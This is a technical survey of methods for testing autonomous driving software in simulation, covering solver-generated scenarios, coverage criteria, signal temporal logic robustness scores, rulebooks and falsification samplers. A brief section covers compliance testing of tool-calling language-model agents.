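Goyal and colleagues tested four open-source driving agents from 2022 and 2023 in CARLA. Their transition system had three lanes, with the tested car in the middle and two other cars that could accelerate, brake and change lanes freely within physical limits, provided nobody crashed. Time advanced in steps of one second. They divided the surroundings of the tested car into eight cells, such as "ahead in the same lane" or "behind on the right". An abstract scenario had the two other cars occupy one pair of cells and, later, another pair. In symbols, the claim given to the model checker was

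¬F(car1 = A₁ ∧ car2 = A₂ ∧ X F(car1 = B₁ ∧ car2 = B₂))

where F means "at some point" and X means "from the next step". Two cars at two moments, with eight cells each, give 8⁴ = 4,096 scenarios. Goyal and colleagues selected 144 of these, partly by removing mirror images. The model checker solved 142 within its limit of 1,000 seconds, and the other two within 1,300.

Each abstract scenario produced 12 simulations, one for each combination of four kinds of weather and three starting positions for the other cars, so each agent drove 1,728 runs. The requirements were to reach a goal 200 m away and not to hit a car in front. An abstract scenario counted as covered if at least one of its 12 runs reproduced it.

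| Agent | Runs that reproduced the intended scenario | Runs with a crash | Crashes within the intended scenario | Runs that missed the goal | Abstract scenarios covered, of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 816 | 253 | 81 | 229 | 90 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 610 | 228 | 85 | 230 | 86 |
| TCP | 235 | 19 | 1 | 1,020 | 64 |
| LAV | 231 | 222 | 18 | 743 | 35 |

The solver met its conditions exactly in the abstract model, but only 27% of the 6,912 simulations reproduced the scenario. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to differences between the model and the simulator. The model assumed a steady cruising speed, while the agents' speed varied by up to 1 m/s either way. It also limited acceleration to 5.6 m/s² and braking to 4.6 m/s², while some CARLA cars reached 12 and 15 m/s². The scripts for the other cars specified how far to drive but could not refer to the tested car's position,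 so a small difference in that car's speed was enough to prevent the scenario.

Of the 722 crashes, 537 occurred in runs that did not reproduce the intended scenario, so a tester who kept only failures within that scenario would have discarded them. Some of these crashes may have prevented the second arrangement of cars from forming.

TCP stopped whenever another vehicle approached in the next lane and failed to reach the goal in 59% of runs, so its single crash in a reproduced scenario and its low total do not show that it is safe. Without the requirement to reach the goal, an agent that never moved would score best.

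The starting positions affected the crash count more than the weather did. TF++ had 195 of its 228 crashes, and Interfuser 160 of its 253, when the other cars started 4 m behind and so cut in closer. Interfuser crashed slightly more often at clear noon (69 runs) than in rain at night (62). But these weather settings in CARLA affect only the cameras, not the grip of the road, so the study could not find failures caused by longer braking distances in the wet. Weather still mattered in individual cases. In one scenario, Interfuser crashed in the night rain but in none of the other three kinds of weather. A car from the left moved in front of it, and then a second cut in from the right. Interfuser kept its throttle at 75% with the second car already in its lane and braked only after the impact.

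### From a declarative script to a simulation

In VIVAS the tester writes the transition system by hand. An alternative starts from OpenSCENARIO DSL, an industry language that describes what should happen in a scenario and leaves open how. An overtaking script, for example, states that car 1 starts 10 to 20 m behind car 2 in the same lane, is later in the lane to its left, then gets ahead, and ends 5 to 10 m in front of it in the same lane. The script gives no speeds, trajectories or timings. (The older OpenSCENARIO XML spells out each step.)

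*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents RoadLogic, an open-source tool that fills in the missing details. It first translates the script into a symbolic automaton, a diagram of the scenario's phases in which each arrow is labelled with a condition, such as "car 1 is left of car 2". It then turns the conditions into a planning problem for answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which the user writes rules and the solver returns sets of facts consistent with all of them. The plan places cars on a grid whose cells are one metre long and one lane wide. The solver searches for a plan of one time step, then two, and so on, until it finds one that satisfies every condition in order. Fixed background rules forbid collisions and consecutive lane changes.

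The resulting plan is a list of waypoints for each car. A motion planner steers the simulated cars through these waypoints along paths that a real car could follow. A monitor built from the same automaton then checks the recorded run. If the run does not match the script, RoadLogic rejects it and makes a new plan.

Bartocci and colleagues tested RoadLogic on seven scripts for following, overtaking, changing lanes and avoiding an obstacle. It generated ten simulations for each, and all 70 conformed to their scripts. Most took minutes, and most of that time was spent on simulation. The exception was an overtaking scenario in which the slower car had to keep its lane. It needed a longer plan, and the solver became the bottleneck.

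The tests were less varied than the perfect score suggests. The solver searches depth-first and usually makes a new plan by changing only the last step of the previous one, so the ten simulations of a script were often nearly the same. Bartocci and colleagues then randomized quantities such as the starting distances before each call to the solver, and generated 50 simulations per script. The results varied much more, but some runs no longer conformed, others timed out, and computing times rose. The motion planner drove all the cars in these experiments, so the figures measure how reliably RoadLogic produces a scenario, not how many faults its scenarios would expose in other driving software.

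A solver can also satisfy the engineer's script in ways the engineer did not intend. In one run, car 2 moved into the left lane by itself, and car 1 ended up in front of it there. Every condition in the overtaking script held, but car 1 had not overtaken in the intended sense. Adding a condition that kept car 2 in its lane fixed the problem. A monitor could not have caught this error because it checks the same script.

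### Constraints written by a language model

*Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (Rong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the constraints for a solver. GPT-5 reads a description of a scenario at a junction, chooses a route for the other car, and writes constraints first in pseudocode and then in Python. For example, a constraint might require the other car to begin braking when it is 20 m from the point where the two cars' paths cross and the tested car is 30 m from it. GPT-5 also divides the other car's motion into pieces with constant acceleration. Z3, an SMT solver (one that combines logic with theories such as arithmetic), then finds a starting position for that car and a speed, acceleration and duration for each piece.

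The solver can only predict the tested car's motion, not control it. Suppose a test requires the car in front to stop when the tested car is 40 m behind. Before the test, the solver predicts that the tested car will drive at 20 m/s and schedules the stop after 5 seconds. If the tested car instead drives at 16 m/s because of fog, it is still 60 m behind when the car in front stops, and the test does not produce the required situation. Rong and colleagues address this by adding the current state of both cars to the constraints and solving again at regular intervals. Scenic's interrupts also react to the tested car, but the programmer has to work out in advance which trigger will produce the desired encounter.

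The comparison used four scenarios with hand-written constraints, which excluded errors by the language model. Solving again during the run gave a 23% higher success rate overall than following a fixed plan. It helped in only two of the four scenarios, where the other car's actions had to depend on the tested car. In a third, it did slightly worse because the solver sometimes found no solution mid-run.

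For the full system, Rong and colleagues wrote 80 descriptions, used 20 for development and tested on the rest. Their method succeeded more often than ProSim, a neural traffic model, even though they gave ProSim waypoints from the solver's plans. ProSim mostly failed on timing, for example by accelerating too slowly to reach the crossing point at the same time as the tested car. The comparison favours the solver somewhat, because the success criteria reward exact timing and ProSim is designed to imitate ordinary traffic. GPT-5 took minutes to write the constraints for each scenario, but only had to do so once. The solver had a limit of 10 seconds and usually finished within a fraction of a second.

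The method handles one other car, which always follows the centre of its lane and so cannot swerve. Its motion is physically possible, but Rong and colleagues did not measure whether real drivers behave that way. They also hand-wrote the code that judges success, so a new description needs either a new hand-written check or trust in GPT-5's interpretation of it. TARGET, a system by Zheng and colleagues, divides the work in a similar way. It uses a language model to translate traffic rules into a small formal language, checks the result against that language, and finds routes and parameters by symbolic search.

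### Tests for software agents

Language-model agents that call software tools pose a related problem, because many sequences of calls may be correct. Suppose a shop's agent must verify a customer's identity before it issues a refund. If it verifies the identity afterwards, the final state of the database is the same as in a correct run, so a test that inspects only that state misses the violation. Another language model can judge the record, but its answers vary. *MANTRA* (2026) instead models the rules as a transition system W = (X, T, δ). X contains the possible values of the relevant variables, such as "identity verified". T is the set of tools, and for each tool t, δₜ(x, x′, a) holds if a call with arguments a may take the state from x to x′. The model defines which sequences of calls comply, and an SMT solver validates the resulting tests. Because a complete model could be prohibitively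 large, *MANTRA* builds a separate model for each sample of the rules.

The rules can be hard to obtain because they are often spread across system prompts and tool definitions, and some are only implied. *AgenTest* (2026) extracts them and makes each one an explicit test target, which it uses to set up the environment, conduct a multi-turn conversation and detect a violation. An extracted rule can be wrong, in which case a correct agent fails the test.

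### Coverage and what it leaves out

A solver can produce scenarios indefinitely, so the tester needs a criterion for when to stop. VIVAS uses combinations of predicates. Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Paracosm*, a testing tool for simulated driving, define two others. A set of tests is *k-wise covering* if, for any k of the discrete features, every combination of their values appears in some test. For continuous features, they scale each range to run from 0 to 1 and measure *dispersion*, the volume of the largest box that contains no test:

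dispersion(A) = sup { vol(B) : B contains no test in A }

Lower dispersion means better coverage. A small case of each shows how much remains untested:

| Criterion | Small case | Tests needed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate combinations | Fog or clear air, speed above or below 15 m/s | 4 | One test at 15.2 m/s in fog passes and covers the combination, but the car fails above 15.6 m/s. |
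| k-wise, with k = 2 | Fog, darkness and a wet road, each present or absent | 4 of 8 combinations | The tests "none", "fog and dark", "fog and wet" and "dark and wet" cover every pair but never all three together. |
| Dispersion of 0.2 | Speeds from 10 to 20 m/s | 4, at 12, 14, 16 and 18 m/s | A failure confined to speeds between 16.2 and 17.8 m/s goes unnoticed. |

Predicate combinations multiply quickly. Adding a third car would raise the number of highway scenarios from 4,096 to 262,144. Even the original 4,096, with 12 runs each at five minutes per run, would take one machine about 170 days per agent.

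The number of tests needed for k-wise coverage grows much more slowly. Majumdar and colleagues show that 2ᵏ(k log N − log δ) random tests of N yes-or-no features form a k-wise covering set with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten features and k = 2, 31 tests cover every pair with 95% probability, while testing every combination would take 1,024. The result assumes that each feature is present in half the tests, so a scenario program with fog in 5% of scenes needs many more runs.

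Random sampling does worse on dispersion. Four random speeds leave a largest gap of 4.6 m/s on average, compared with 2 m/s for four evenly spaced ones, so Majumdar and colleagues use deterministic sequences that spread the tests out. In fog the braking car fails over a range of 4.4 m/s, or 0.44 of the scale, so any set of foggy tests with a dispersion below 0.44 must include a failure. The single hand-written fog test, at 15 m/s, has a dispersion of 0.5, and the failures lie in a gap it leaves. A tester can know the 0.44 threshold only after learning how wide the failing range is. Majumdar and colleagues combine the criteria by requiring low dispersion for every combination of discrete values in the test set, which here means a spread of speeds in fog and another in clear air.

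The same kind of count can show what random simulation has missed. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) recorded 100 runs of random CARLA traffic and analysed each from the viewpoint of every vehicle, which gave 1,104 hours of driving. They sorted this driving into classes by features such as road type, manoeuvre, weather and traffic density. The recordings contained only 26% of all the classes and missed 3,702. For example, heavy traffic never coincided with a stop sign, and no car overtook at a red light. A list of the missing classes helps a tester decide what to generate next, although some of them may be impossible.

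### When solvers beat sampling

Solvers have the clearest advantage when the conditions are tight. In the earlier example, rejection sampling took 125,000 attempts to place three cars within 100 m of the tested car. A solver can place them directly because the distance limits are part of the problem it solves. It can also directly generate ordered events, such as the two lane changes before Interfuser's crash. A solver can sometimes prove that a scenario is impossible in the model, so the tester can drop it from the list. The bounded search that Goyal and colleagues used cannot prove this, because it only rules out runs up to a certain length.

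Sampling is faster and simpler than using a solver for loosely constrained scenes, and the simulator supplies the physics. A solver needs its own model of that physics, which has to be simple. Goyal and colleagues modeled lanes without width because more accurate steering would have required nonlinear constraints, which slow the model checker down. Their coverage figures show that such simplifications can lose more scenarios than the solver gains. The simplifications matter less when the other cars can adjust during the run, as in the method of Rong and colleagues.

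Solvers also don't show how often scenarios occur, so estimating risk still requires a probability distribution. In practice, solvers and samplers work well together, with the solver generating the order of events and the sampler drawing the exact speeds, distances and weather. VIVAS works this way, and Goyal and colleagues have built a prototype that passes its abstract scenarios to Scenic.

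## Turning the requirement into a score for each run

The monitor must turn the record of a run into a verdict, and an active sampler also needs a number for how narrowly the run passed or how badly it failed. If the requirement is written in a suitable temporal logic, both can be computed from the record.

### Requirements with time limits

*Signal temporal logic*, or STL, describes quantities that change over time. Its simplest formulas are inequalities, such as gap ≥ 2 for a distance of at least 2 m between two cars. Connectives such as "and", "or" and "not" combine these formulas, and operators with time limits state when they must hold. G[0,20] φ ("always") means that φ holds at every moment of the next 20 seconds, and F[0,20] φ ("eventually") means that it holds at at least one of those moments. The formula φ U[0,20] ψ ("until") means that ψ becomes true within 20 seconds and that φ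 holds up to then. By default, the toolkit of Dreossi and colleagues uses metric temporal logic, which has the same time-limited operators, but it also accepts ordinary code as a monitor.

The braking car's requirement, G[0,20](gap ≥ 2), is unconditional. Most industrial requirements have the form "whenever this trigger occurs, that response holds", according to *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019). In logic, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so a run in which the trigger never occurs meets the requirement. A tester who reports passes for such a requirement should also report how many of the runs contained the trigger.

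### From a formula to a number

Suppose a car must stay below 120 km/h for 30 seconds. One run peaks at 90 km/h and another at 115. Both pass, but the second came much closer to failing. The robustness value, written ρ, shows the difference, at 30 for the first run and 5 for the second. A monitor computes it from the innermost inequalities outwards:

| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
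| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x(t)), the margin by which the inequality holds |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the largest value, over the same t′, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t up to t′ |

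The score of an "and" is the minimum of its parts' scores, because the whole holds only as firmly as its weakest part. "Always" works the same way, taking the minimum over moments in time. An "or" needs only its strongest part, so its score is the maximum, and "eventually" takes the maximum over moments. These rules date from papers published in 2009 and 2010, and *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still uses the same minimum and maximum.

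A run met the requirement if its robustness value is positive and violated it if the value is negative. Zero is inconclusive, because gap > 2 and gap ≥ 2 both have a robustness value of zero when the gap is exactly 2 m, but only gap ≥ 2 is met.

Simulators record time in steps, so the score for "always" is a minimum over the recorded steps. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) gives the example of a requirement that x stay above 3 for 2.1 seconds. The score is the smallest of x₀ − 3, x₁ − 3 and so on, up to the last sample inside the interval. It does not reflect dips between samples. Two cars passing at a relative speed of 30 m/s move 3 m relative to each other between samples taken every 0.1 s, so the samples may miss their closest approach.

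In the braking example the gap shrinks until the car stands still, so the smallest margin is the final gap minus 2 m:

| Run | Final gap | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s in fog | 30 − 6 − 12 = 12 m | +10 |
| 20 m/s in clear air | 50 − 10 − 33.3 = 6.7 m | +4.7 |
| 18 m/s in fog | 30 − 9 − 27 = −6 m | −8 |

A final gap of −6 m means that the car needed 6 m more road than it had.

### When every crash scores the same

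The distance between two cars falls to zero when they touch and goes no lower, so no simulator will record a gap of −6 m. A monitor that uses the recorded distance therefore scores every crash in fog as −2, whereas the formula gives margins of −8 for the crash at 18 m/s and −15.3 for the crash at 20 m/s.

This does not harm a search that stops at the first failure. But a constant score cannot guide a search for the worst crash or an engineer trying to repair the car. If a better detector responds at 33 m in fog instead of 30 m, the margin at 18 m/s improves from −8 to −5, but the recorded score stays at −2.

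The monitor can use the recorded speed at impact to continue the scale below −2. A car that hits the obstacle at u m/s would have needed another u²/12 metres to stop, so the score after a collision becomes −2 − u²/12. A car travelling at 18 m/s in fog hits the obstacle at about 8.5 m/s, so u² is 72 and the score is −8 again. At 20 m/s, it hits at about 12.6 m/s and scores −15.3.

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a driving benchmark, make similar repairs. They score a collision between vehicles by the kinetic energy that the vehicles lose, which grows with the square of the impact speed. Their rule about staying on the drivable area starts from the area of the car that lies outside it. For a car measuring 4.5 by 2 m, this area reaches 9 m² once the whole car has left the road and then stays there, however far the car goes on. They therefore add the square of the distance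 to the road. The score becomes 10 at a distance of 1 m and 109 at 10 m. (In this benchmark a positive score means a violation, the reverse of the STL convention.)

The monitors in the ScenicRules benchmark are short Python functions. According to its documentation, each function receives the state at each time step and returns zero if the rule holds or a positive number if it doesn't. The benchmark then scores the run by taking either the maximum of these values, which gives the worst violation at any step, or their sum, which gives the accumulated violation. The sum also depends on the length of the time step, since halving the step roughly doubles the score. Every compliant step scores zero, even a near miss, so an active sampler gets no information from comparing the runs that pass.

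### Mixed units and hidden terms

Taking a minimum or maximum causes trouble when the parts of a requirement have different scales. Suppose an engineer adds to the braking car's requirement that it must come to rest:

G[0,20](gap ≥ 2) and F[0,20](speed ≤ 0.1)

The margin for the speed is 0.1 minus the speed, so it can never exceed 0.1. The score for an "and" is the smaller of the two values, so at 14 m/s the car scores 0.1 both in clear air, with 24.7 m to spare, and in fog, with only 4.7 m. The extra condition is sensible and the verdicts are still right, but the score no longer shows that fog brings the car closer to failing.

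Dividing each margin by the largest value it can plausibly reach solves the problem here. Dividing the gap margin by 50 m and the speed margin by 0.1 m/s gives the two runs scores of 0.49 and 0.09. This requires some knowledge of the ranges, which engineers may not have before they run the system.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a car's speed must be above 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). In other words, either the engine is at or below 4,000 rpm or the speed is above 20. The score at each moment is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 3,000 rpm the first term is 1,000, so the score is 1,000 whether the speed is 10 or 100, and it doesn't guide a search toward the low speeds needed to violate the requirement. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour changes the limit to 240,000 and makes the imbalance between the two terms 60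 times worse, although the car and the requirement are the same. Zhang and colleagues add that replacing the minimum and maximum with other fixed operations, such as multiplication and addition, does not solve this problem.

Zhang and colleagues address this by keeping the scores for each part of the requirement separate. The search picks one part at a time, tries to lower its score, and returns more often to the parts where it makes more progress relative to the usual size of those parts' scores. In their experiments, changing the units made almost no difference, and the method outperformed Breach, an established falsification tool.

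### Requirements that conflict

Some requirements cannot all be met at once. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues describe a Waymo car in Austin that swerved into the next lane when a scooter rider fell onto the road in front of it. Staying in lane would have meant hitting the rider. If the requirement joins "stay in lane" and "avoid collisions" with "and", the monitor reports a violation whether the car swerves or hits the rider, so the result doesn't show that the driving software chose well.

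Several driving benchmarks score a run by weighting each measure and adding up the results, so enough small faults can outweigh a large one. If a collision deducts 100 points and each second of uncomfortable driving deducts 1, a run with 101 uncomfortable seconds ranks below a run with a collision and no discomfort.

A *rulebook* replaces the weights with priorities. It is a set of rules ordered by importance, though some pairs may be left unranked. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, extended the Berkeley tools to search for violations of rulebooks. Chang, Xu and colleagues, in *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS*, introduced the *error value*, a single number to guide such a search. A rule with m rules below it in the ordering has weight 2ᵐ, and a run's error value is the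 sum of the weights of the rules it breaks.

Suppose there are four rules, with r₄ at the top, r₃ and r₂ tied below it, and r₁ at the bottom. Their weights are 8, 2, 2 and 1. A run that breaks r₄, r₂ and r₁ has an error value of 8 + 2 + 1 = 11. Breaking all four rules gives 13, so the normalised error value is 11/13, or about 0.85. Powers of two ensure that each rule outweighs all the rules below it combined. With five strictly ranked rules, breaking only the top one gives 16, compared with 15 for breaking the other four.

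The error value doesn't reflect how badly a run breaks each rule. Suppose two runs both hit the stopped car, one at 12.6 m/s and the other at 3 m/s, and the slower one also strays from the centre of its lane. The slower crash gets the higher error value. This conflicts with the ordering that Chang, Xu and colleagues wanted to capture, in which a worse violation of a higher-priority rule outweighs any violation of lower-priority ones. They report the severity scores separately.

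A single number also hides which pairs of runs the rulebook leaves unranked. The comparison function described in ScenicRules' *Rulebooks* can return "noncomparable" for two runs, whereas comparing their error values always ranks one run ahead or gives a tie.

Priorities may also have to change during a run. When a stalled car blocks the lane, the car behind it should cross the centre line just in front of the obstacle, but not 100 m before it. In one of Chang, Xu and colleagues' scenarios, a robot must first keep away from a person and later bring that person a box, so no fixed rulebook can hold both rules. They divide such runs into phases, each with its own rulebook and its own sampler. In the first phase of the blocked-lane scenario, 31.3% of runs broke a rule, compared with 5.7% when the search used one rulebook throughout. The driving system was the same in both cases, so the increase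 came from better feedback to the search.

### Nineteen rules and a test against human judgment

ScenicRules is the most extensive attempt so far to write such a requirement for driving. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues collected 19 objectives from earlier work, covering collisions, the drivable area and the correct side of the road, time to collision, clearance from pedestrians and vehicles, the speed limit, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Most are STL formulas with a severity score. The rest are quantities to minimise, such as distance from the lane centre, and each needs a threshold to define when a run violates it.

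Nineteen rules can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so Chang, Beyazit and colleagues sort them into seven groups and set priorities mostly between groups. A user can then adapt the rulebook by moving a whole group, for example by ranking progress above the rules on road compliance for an ambulance on duty.

They tested the rulebook on a public dataset of 92 driving scenarios in which people had compared pairs of possible paths for a car. For each pair, they checked whether the rulebook preferred the same path as the human consensus. Limits in the data forced them to leave out progress and comfort. The rulebook agreed with the consensus on 80.9% of pairs. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, reached 82.3% after training on the same dataset, and an earlier rulebook combined with a decision tree reached 78.4%. The rulebook came close to the median human annotator, who agreed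 with the consensus about 84% of the time.

That comparison is encouraging, but one person's deviations from the consensus tend to disappear when many people vote, while a rulebook repeats its mistake whenever the same situation comes up. A search can find that situation again and again.

The exact wording of a rule also matters:

| Change to the rules | Agreement with people | Pairs with a different preferred path | Pairs with a different deciding rule |
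|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.97% | – | – |
| Add up clearance violations instead of taking the worst one | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| Call a vehicle "front", "left" or "right" by the tested car's heading instead of its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Require only the car's centre, not the whole car, to be on the correct side | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

The most instructive change, to "front", "left" and "right", altered the preferred path in only 23 pairs, but in 251 pairs a different rule decided which path was preferred. The overall agreement would therefore show almost no effect, even though an engineer who used the violated rules to decide what to repair would often get a different answer.

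### What a counterexample share of 77 to 99% means

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues then used the rulebook to test two driving agents in the MetaDrive simulator. The first is a conventional planner that follows a given path with a feedback controller, and the second is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They ran both in 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accident scenarios.

To choose the common scenarios, they described each candidate by attributes such as the tested car's manoeuvre and the other vehicles' positions. They kept 100 of 1,616 combinations without pedestrians and 100 of 3,232 with one pedestrian. Every combination they dropped differs from a kept one in at most two attributes. The combinations without pedestrians have only five attributes, so changing two can produce quite a different situation. The near-accident scenarios come from California collision reports, which a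 language model turned into Scenic programs that typically needed minor corrections by hand.

Each agent drove every scenario 30 times, for 13,620 runs in total. A sampler guided the runs towards violations. VRU stands for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

| Scenarios | Agent | Runs that broke at least one rule | Average normalised error value | Different combinations of broken rules |
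|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, no VRU | Conventional | 76.6% | 0.127 | 168 |
| Common, no VRU | Learned | 96.9% | 0.134 | 205 |
| Common, with VRU | Conventional | 86.4% | 0.124 | 291 |
| Common, with VRU | Learned | 97.7% | 0.161 | 350 |
| Near-accident, no VRU | Conventional | 99.3% | 0.470 | 144 |
| Near-accident, no VRU | Learned | 96.5% | 0.252 | 100 |
| Near-accident, with VRU | Conventional | 98.0% | 0.265 | 32 |
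| Near-accident, with VRU | Learned | 92.7% | 0.105 | 40 |

A run counts as a counterexample if it breaks any rule, and a jerky stop counts as much as a crash. A long list of rules therefore produces alarming percentages almost automatically. Five of the 19 rules concern vulnerable road users, which leaves 14 for scenarios without them. If a car broke each of 14 rules independently in 10% of runs, 77% of its runs would break at least one. With 19 rules, 86% would. Real violations are not independent, so these figures are close to the conventional planner's results only by coincidence, but they show how little we can learn about any single rule from the share of counterexamples.

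In some near-accident scenarios a violation may be unavoidable, for example when another car cuts in closer than the required clearance. It would be fairer to score such a run by its distance from the best achievable run than by its distance from full compliance.

The average error values are more informative. In near-accidents without vulnerable road users, both agents broke a rule in nearly every run, but the conventional planner's average error was almost twice the learned policy's. In the common scenarios, the learned policy did slightly worse than the planner. These comparisons are sound only between agents under the same rulebook. Chang, Xu and colleagues warn that normalised error values may not be comparable across rulebooks. This warning applies to ScenicRules' *Falsification of Driving Systems*, which uses separate rulebooks for scenarios with and without vulnerable road users.

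The averages also limit how many of the failures can be serious. In a strictly ranked rulebook, the top rule carries just over half the total weight. If the rulebook here were strictly ranked, an average of 0.127 would mean at most about a quarter of the runs broke the top rule. It would be simpler to report the share of runs that broke each rule, with collisions listed separately.

The combination of rules that a run breaks helps with diagnosis. In one scenario, the tested car goes straight through a junction while an oncoming car turns left across its path. In one run, the tested car fails to yield and collides. In another, it swerves and avoids the collision but leaves the drivable area on the wrong side of the road. Each run counts as one counterexample, but the two need different repairs.

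### How a wrong requirement shows itself

A monitor applies the requirement exactly as written, so people find mistakes in the requirement only by looking at the runs. Some violations turn out to be harmless. In one scenario from the human-preference data, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The default rulebook ranks a lane change higher because it gives them more room, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians were the ones who had come close. Ranking the rules on predictable behaviour above those on clearance fixed this case. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues suggest that rules should also consider who caused a violation.

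Choosing the best order of priorities separately for each scenario raised agreement with human judgments to about 86%. Part of that gain comes from choosing the orders to fit those same judgments. Still, the result supports the view that no single order suits every situation.

The opposite mistake, a dangerous run that the monitor accepts, is harder to notice. Suppose the tested car follows another car with a gap of 3 m, both at 20 m/s. This satisfies the 2 m requirement. It also satisfies the benchmark's rule on time to collision between vehicles, which assumes that both cars keep their current speed and so never collide. But if the car in front brakes at 6 m/s² and the tested car does the same half a second later, the tested car needs 10 m more road to stop, and it crashes. Only a rule on following distance, with a threshold that suits the speed, would reject this run.

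Engineers tend to watch the runs that fail, since the tool reports those. To find errors that let bad runs pass, they also have to watch some of the accepted runs. They can start with runs that score just above zero, but the tailgating car would score highly on any rule that ignores the danger, so the sample should also include some runs picked at random.

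## Searching for runs that violate the requirement

With the robustness value, the search for failures becomes a minimisation problem. Let x be a set of semantic feature values, such as a speed and a weather setting, and let ρ(x) be the robustness value of the run that x produces. The search has N runs to find an x with ρ(x) < 0. The sampler, simulator and monitor repeat their cycle until all N runs are used, and an active sampler uses each ρ(x) to choose the next x.

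A single run in a detailed driving simulator can take a minute or more, which limits how many runs a search can use. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A sampler that suits one task may be useless for another.

### Samplers that ignore the score

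Uniform random sampling gives every permitted value the same chance. It needs no tuning, all its runs can execute in parallel, and it provides the baseline that any more sophisticated method has to beat. Sampling from a scenario program is also random but follows the program's probabilities. A tester who wants to estimate a failure rate should use one of these two methods.

The Halton sequence is deterministic and covers the feature space evenly. To get the i-th point, the sampler writes i in a prime base, reverses the digits and puts them after the radix point. In base 2 the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0.5, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.125, which in the braking example are speeds of 15, 12.5, 17.5 and 11.25 m/s. Fog can use base 3, with values below 0.05 meaning fog. The ninth run is then the first foggy one, at 15.625 m/s, and it fails with a margin of −0.16 m. Nine random runs would have only an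 18% chance of including a failure. Finding a failure this early is partly luck, but swapping the two bases only delays the first failure to run 16.

A Halton search covers the space evenly wherever it stops, whereas a grid does so only once it is finished. It suits an initial search over a few features. With 20 features, the largest base is 71, and the first 70 values in that base increase in order from 1/71 to 70/71, so the early runs cover the space badly.

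### Samplers that follow the score

Simulated annealing changes the current x slightly and moves to the new point if the score falls. If the score rises by Δ, it moves anyway with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T shrinks over time. With T = 5, the sampler accepts a rise of 5 m in the margin 37% of the time, and with T = 1 less than 1% of the time. These early uphill moves help it leave dead ends. A search that only changed the speed in clear air, for instance, would get stuck at 20 m/s with a margin of 4.7 m. Annealing is easy to apply, but it visits one point after another and often needs hundreds of runs. (In 2019 Dreossi and colleagues listed it among the passive samplers. A later tutorial by Seshia and colleagues lists it as active, which fits better, since each move depends on the score.)

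Genetic algorithms keep a population of situations, discard those with high scores, and combine and mutate the rest. At least eight of the 32 driving studies that Zhong and colleagues compare use an evolutionary method of this kind.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the runs so far. The model predicts a score for every untested x and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The sampler then picks a point where the score may be low, either because the prediction is low or because the uncertainty is high. Suppose three runs in fog, at 10, 12 and 14 m/s, have margins of 14.7, 10 and 4.7 m. All three pass, but even a straight line through the last two gives −0.7 m at 16 m/s, so the sampler tries higher speeds. The true margin at 16 m/s is −1.3 m. This method is worth trying when each run takes a lot of time or computation, the features are few and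 mostly continuous, and the score changes smoothly.

### A round of cross-entropy sampling

Cross-entropy sampling starts with a probability distribution and repeatedly refits it to the worst runs. Suppose the sampler draws 200 runs from the braking program. About 10 of them are foggy, and four or five fail. The sampler keeps the 20 runs with the lowest margins. These have margins below about 7.3 m, which corresponds to speeds above 19.3 m/s in clear air and above 13 m/s in fog. About 13 of the kept runs are clear and 7 are foggy.

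The sampler now refits the probability of fog to these 20 runs, which raises it from 5% to about 35% even though most of the runs passed. If speeds stay uniform, 44% of foggy runs fail, so about 15% of the next batch fails, up from 2.2%.

The sampler in VerifAI, the toolkit of Dreossi and colleagues, also refits the distributions of the other features. It splits each feature's range into equal buckets and raises the probability of the buckets that produced failures. Here it would favour high speeds, and about 30% of runs would fail. But it refits each distribution separately, so it can't represent that 13 m/s is worth testing in fog but not in clear air.

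The 15% and 30% figures are not failure probabilities under the original distribution, because the sampler has changed how often it draws fog and high speeds. A tester can correct for this by weighting each foggy run by 0.05/0.35, or one seventh, which turns 15.5% back into 2.2%. This correction, called importance sampling, works only if every situation that can fail still has some chance of being drawn. In a second round with uniform speeds, about 70 of the 200 runs would be foggy, and the 20 lowest margins would all come from foggy runs above 17 m/s. The update would then set the probability of fog to 100%, and the sampler would never test clear air again. Mixing some of the original distribution into every update prevents this.

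### Bandits for several requirements

A sampler that concentrates on known failures may overlook others. The multi-armed bandit sampler in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* treats each bucket as a slot machine with an unknown payout. After t runs, it scores bucket j by

Qⱼ = μⱼ + √(2 ln t / Tⱼ)

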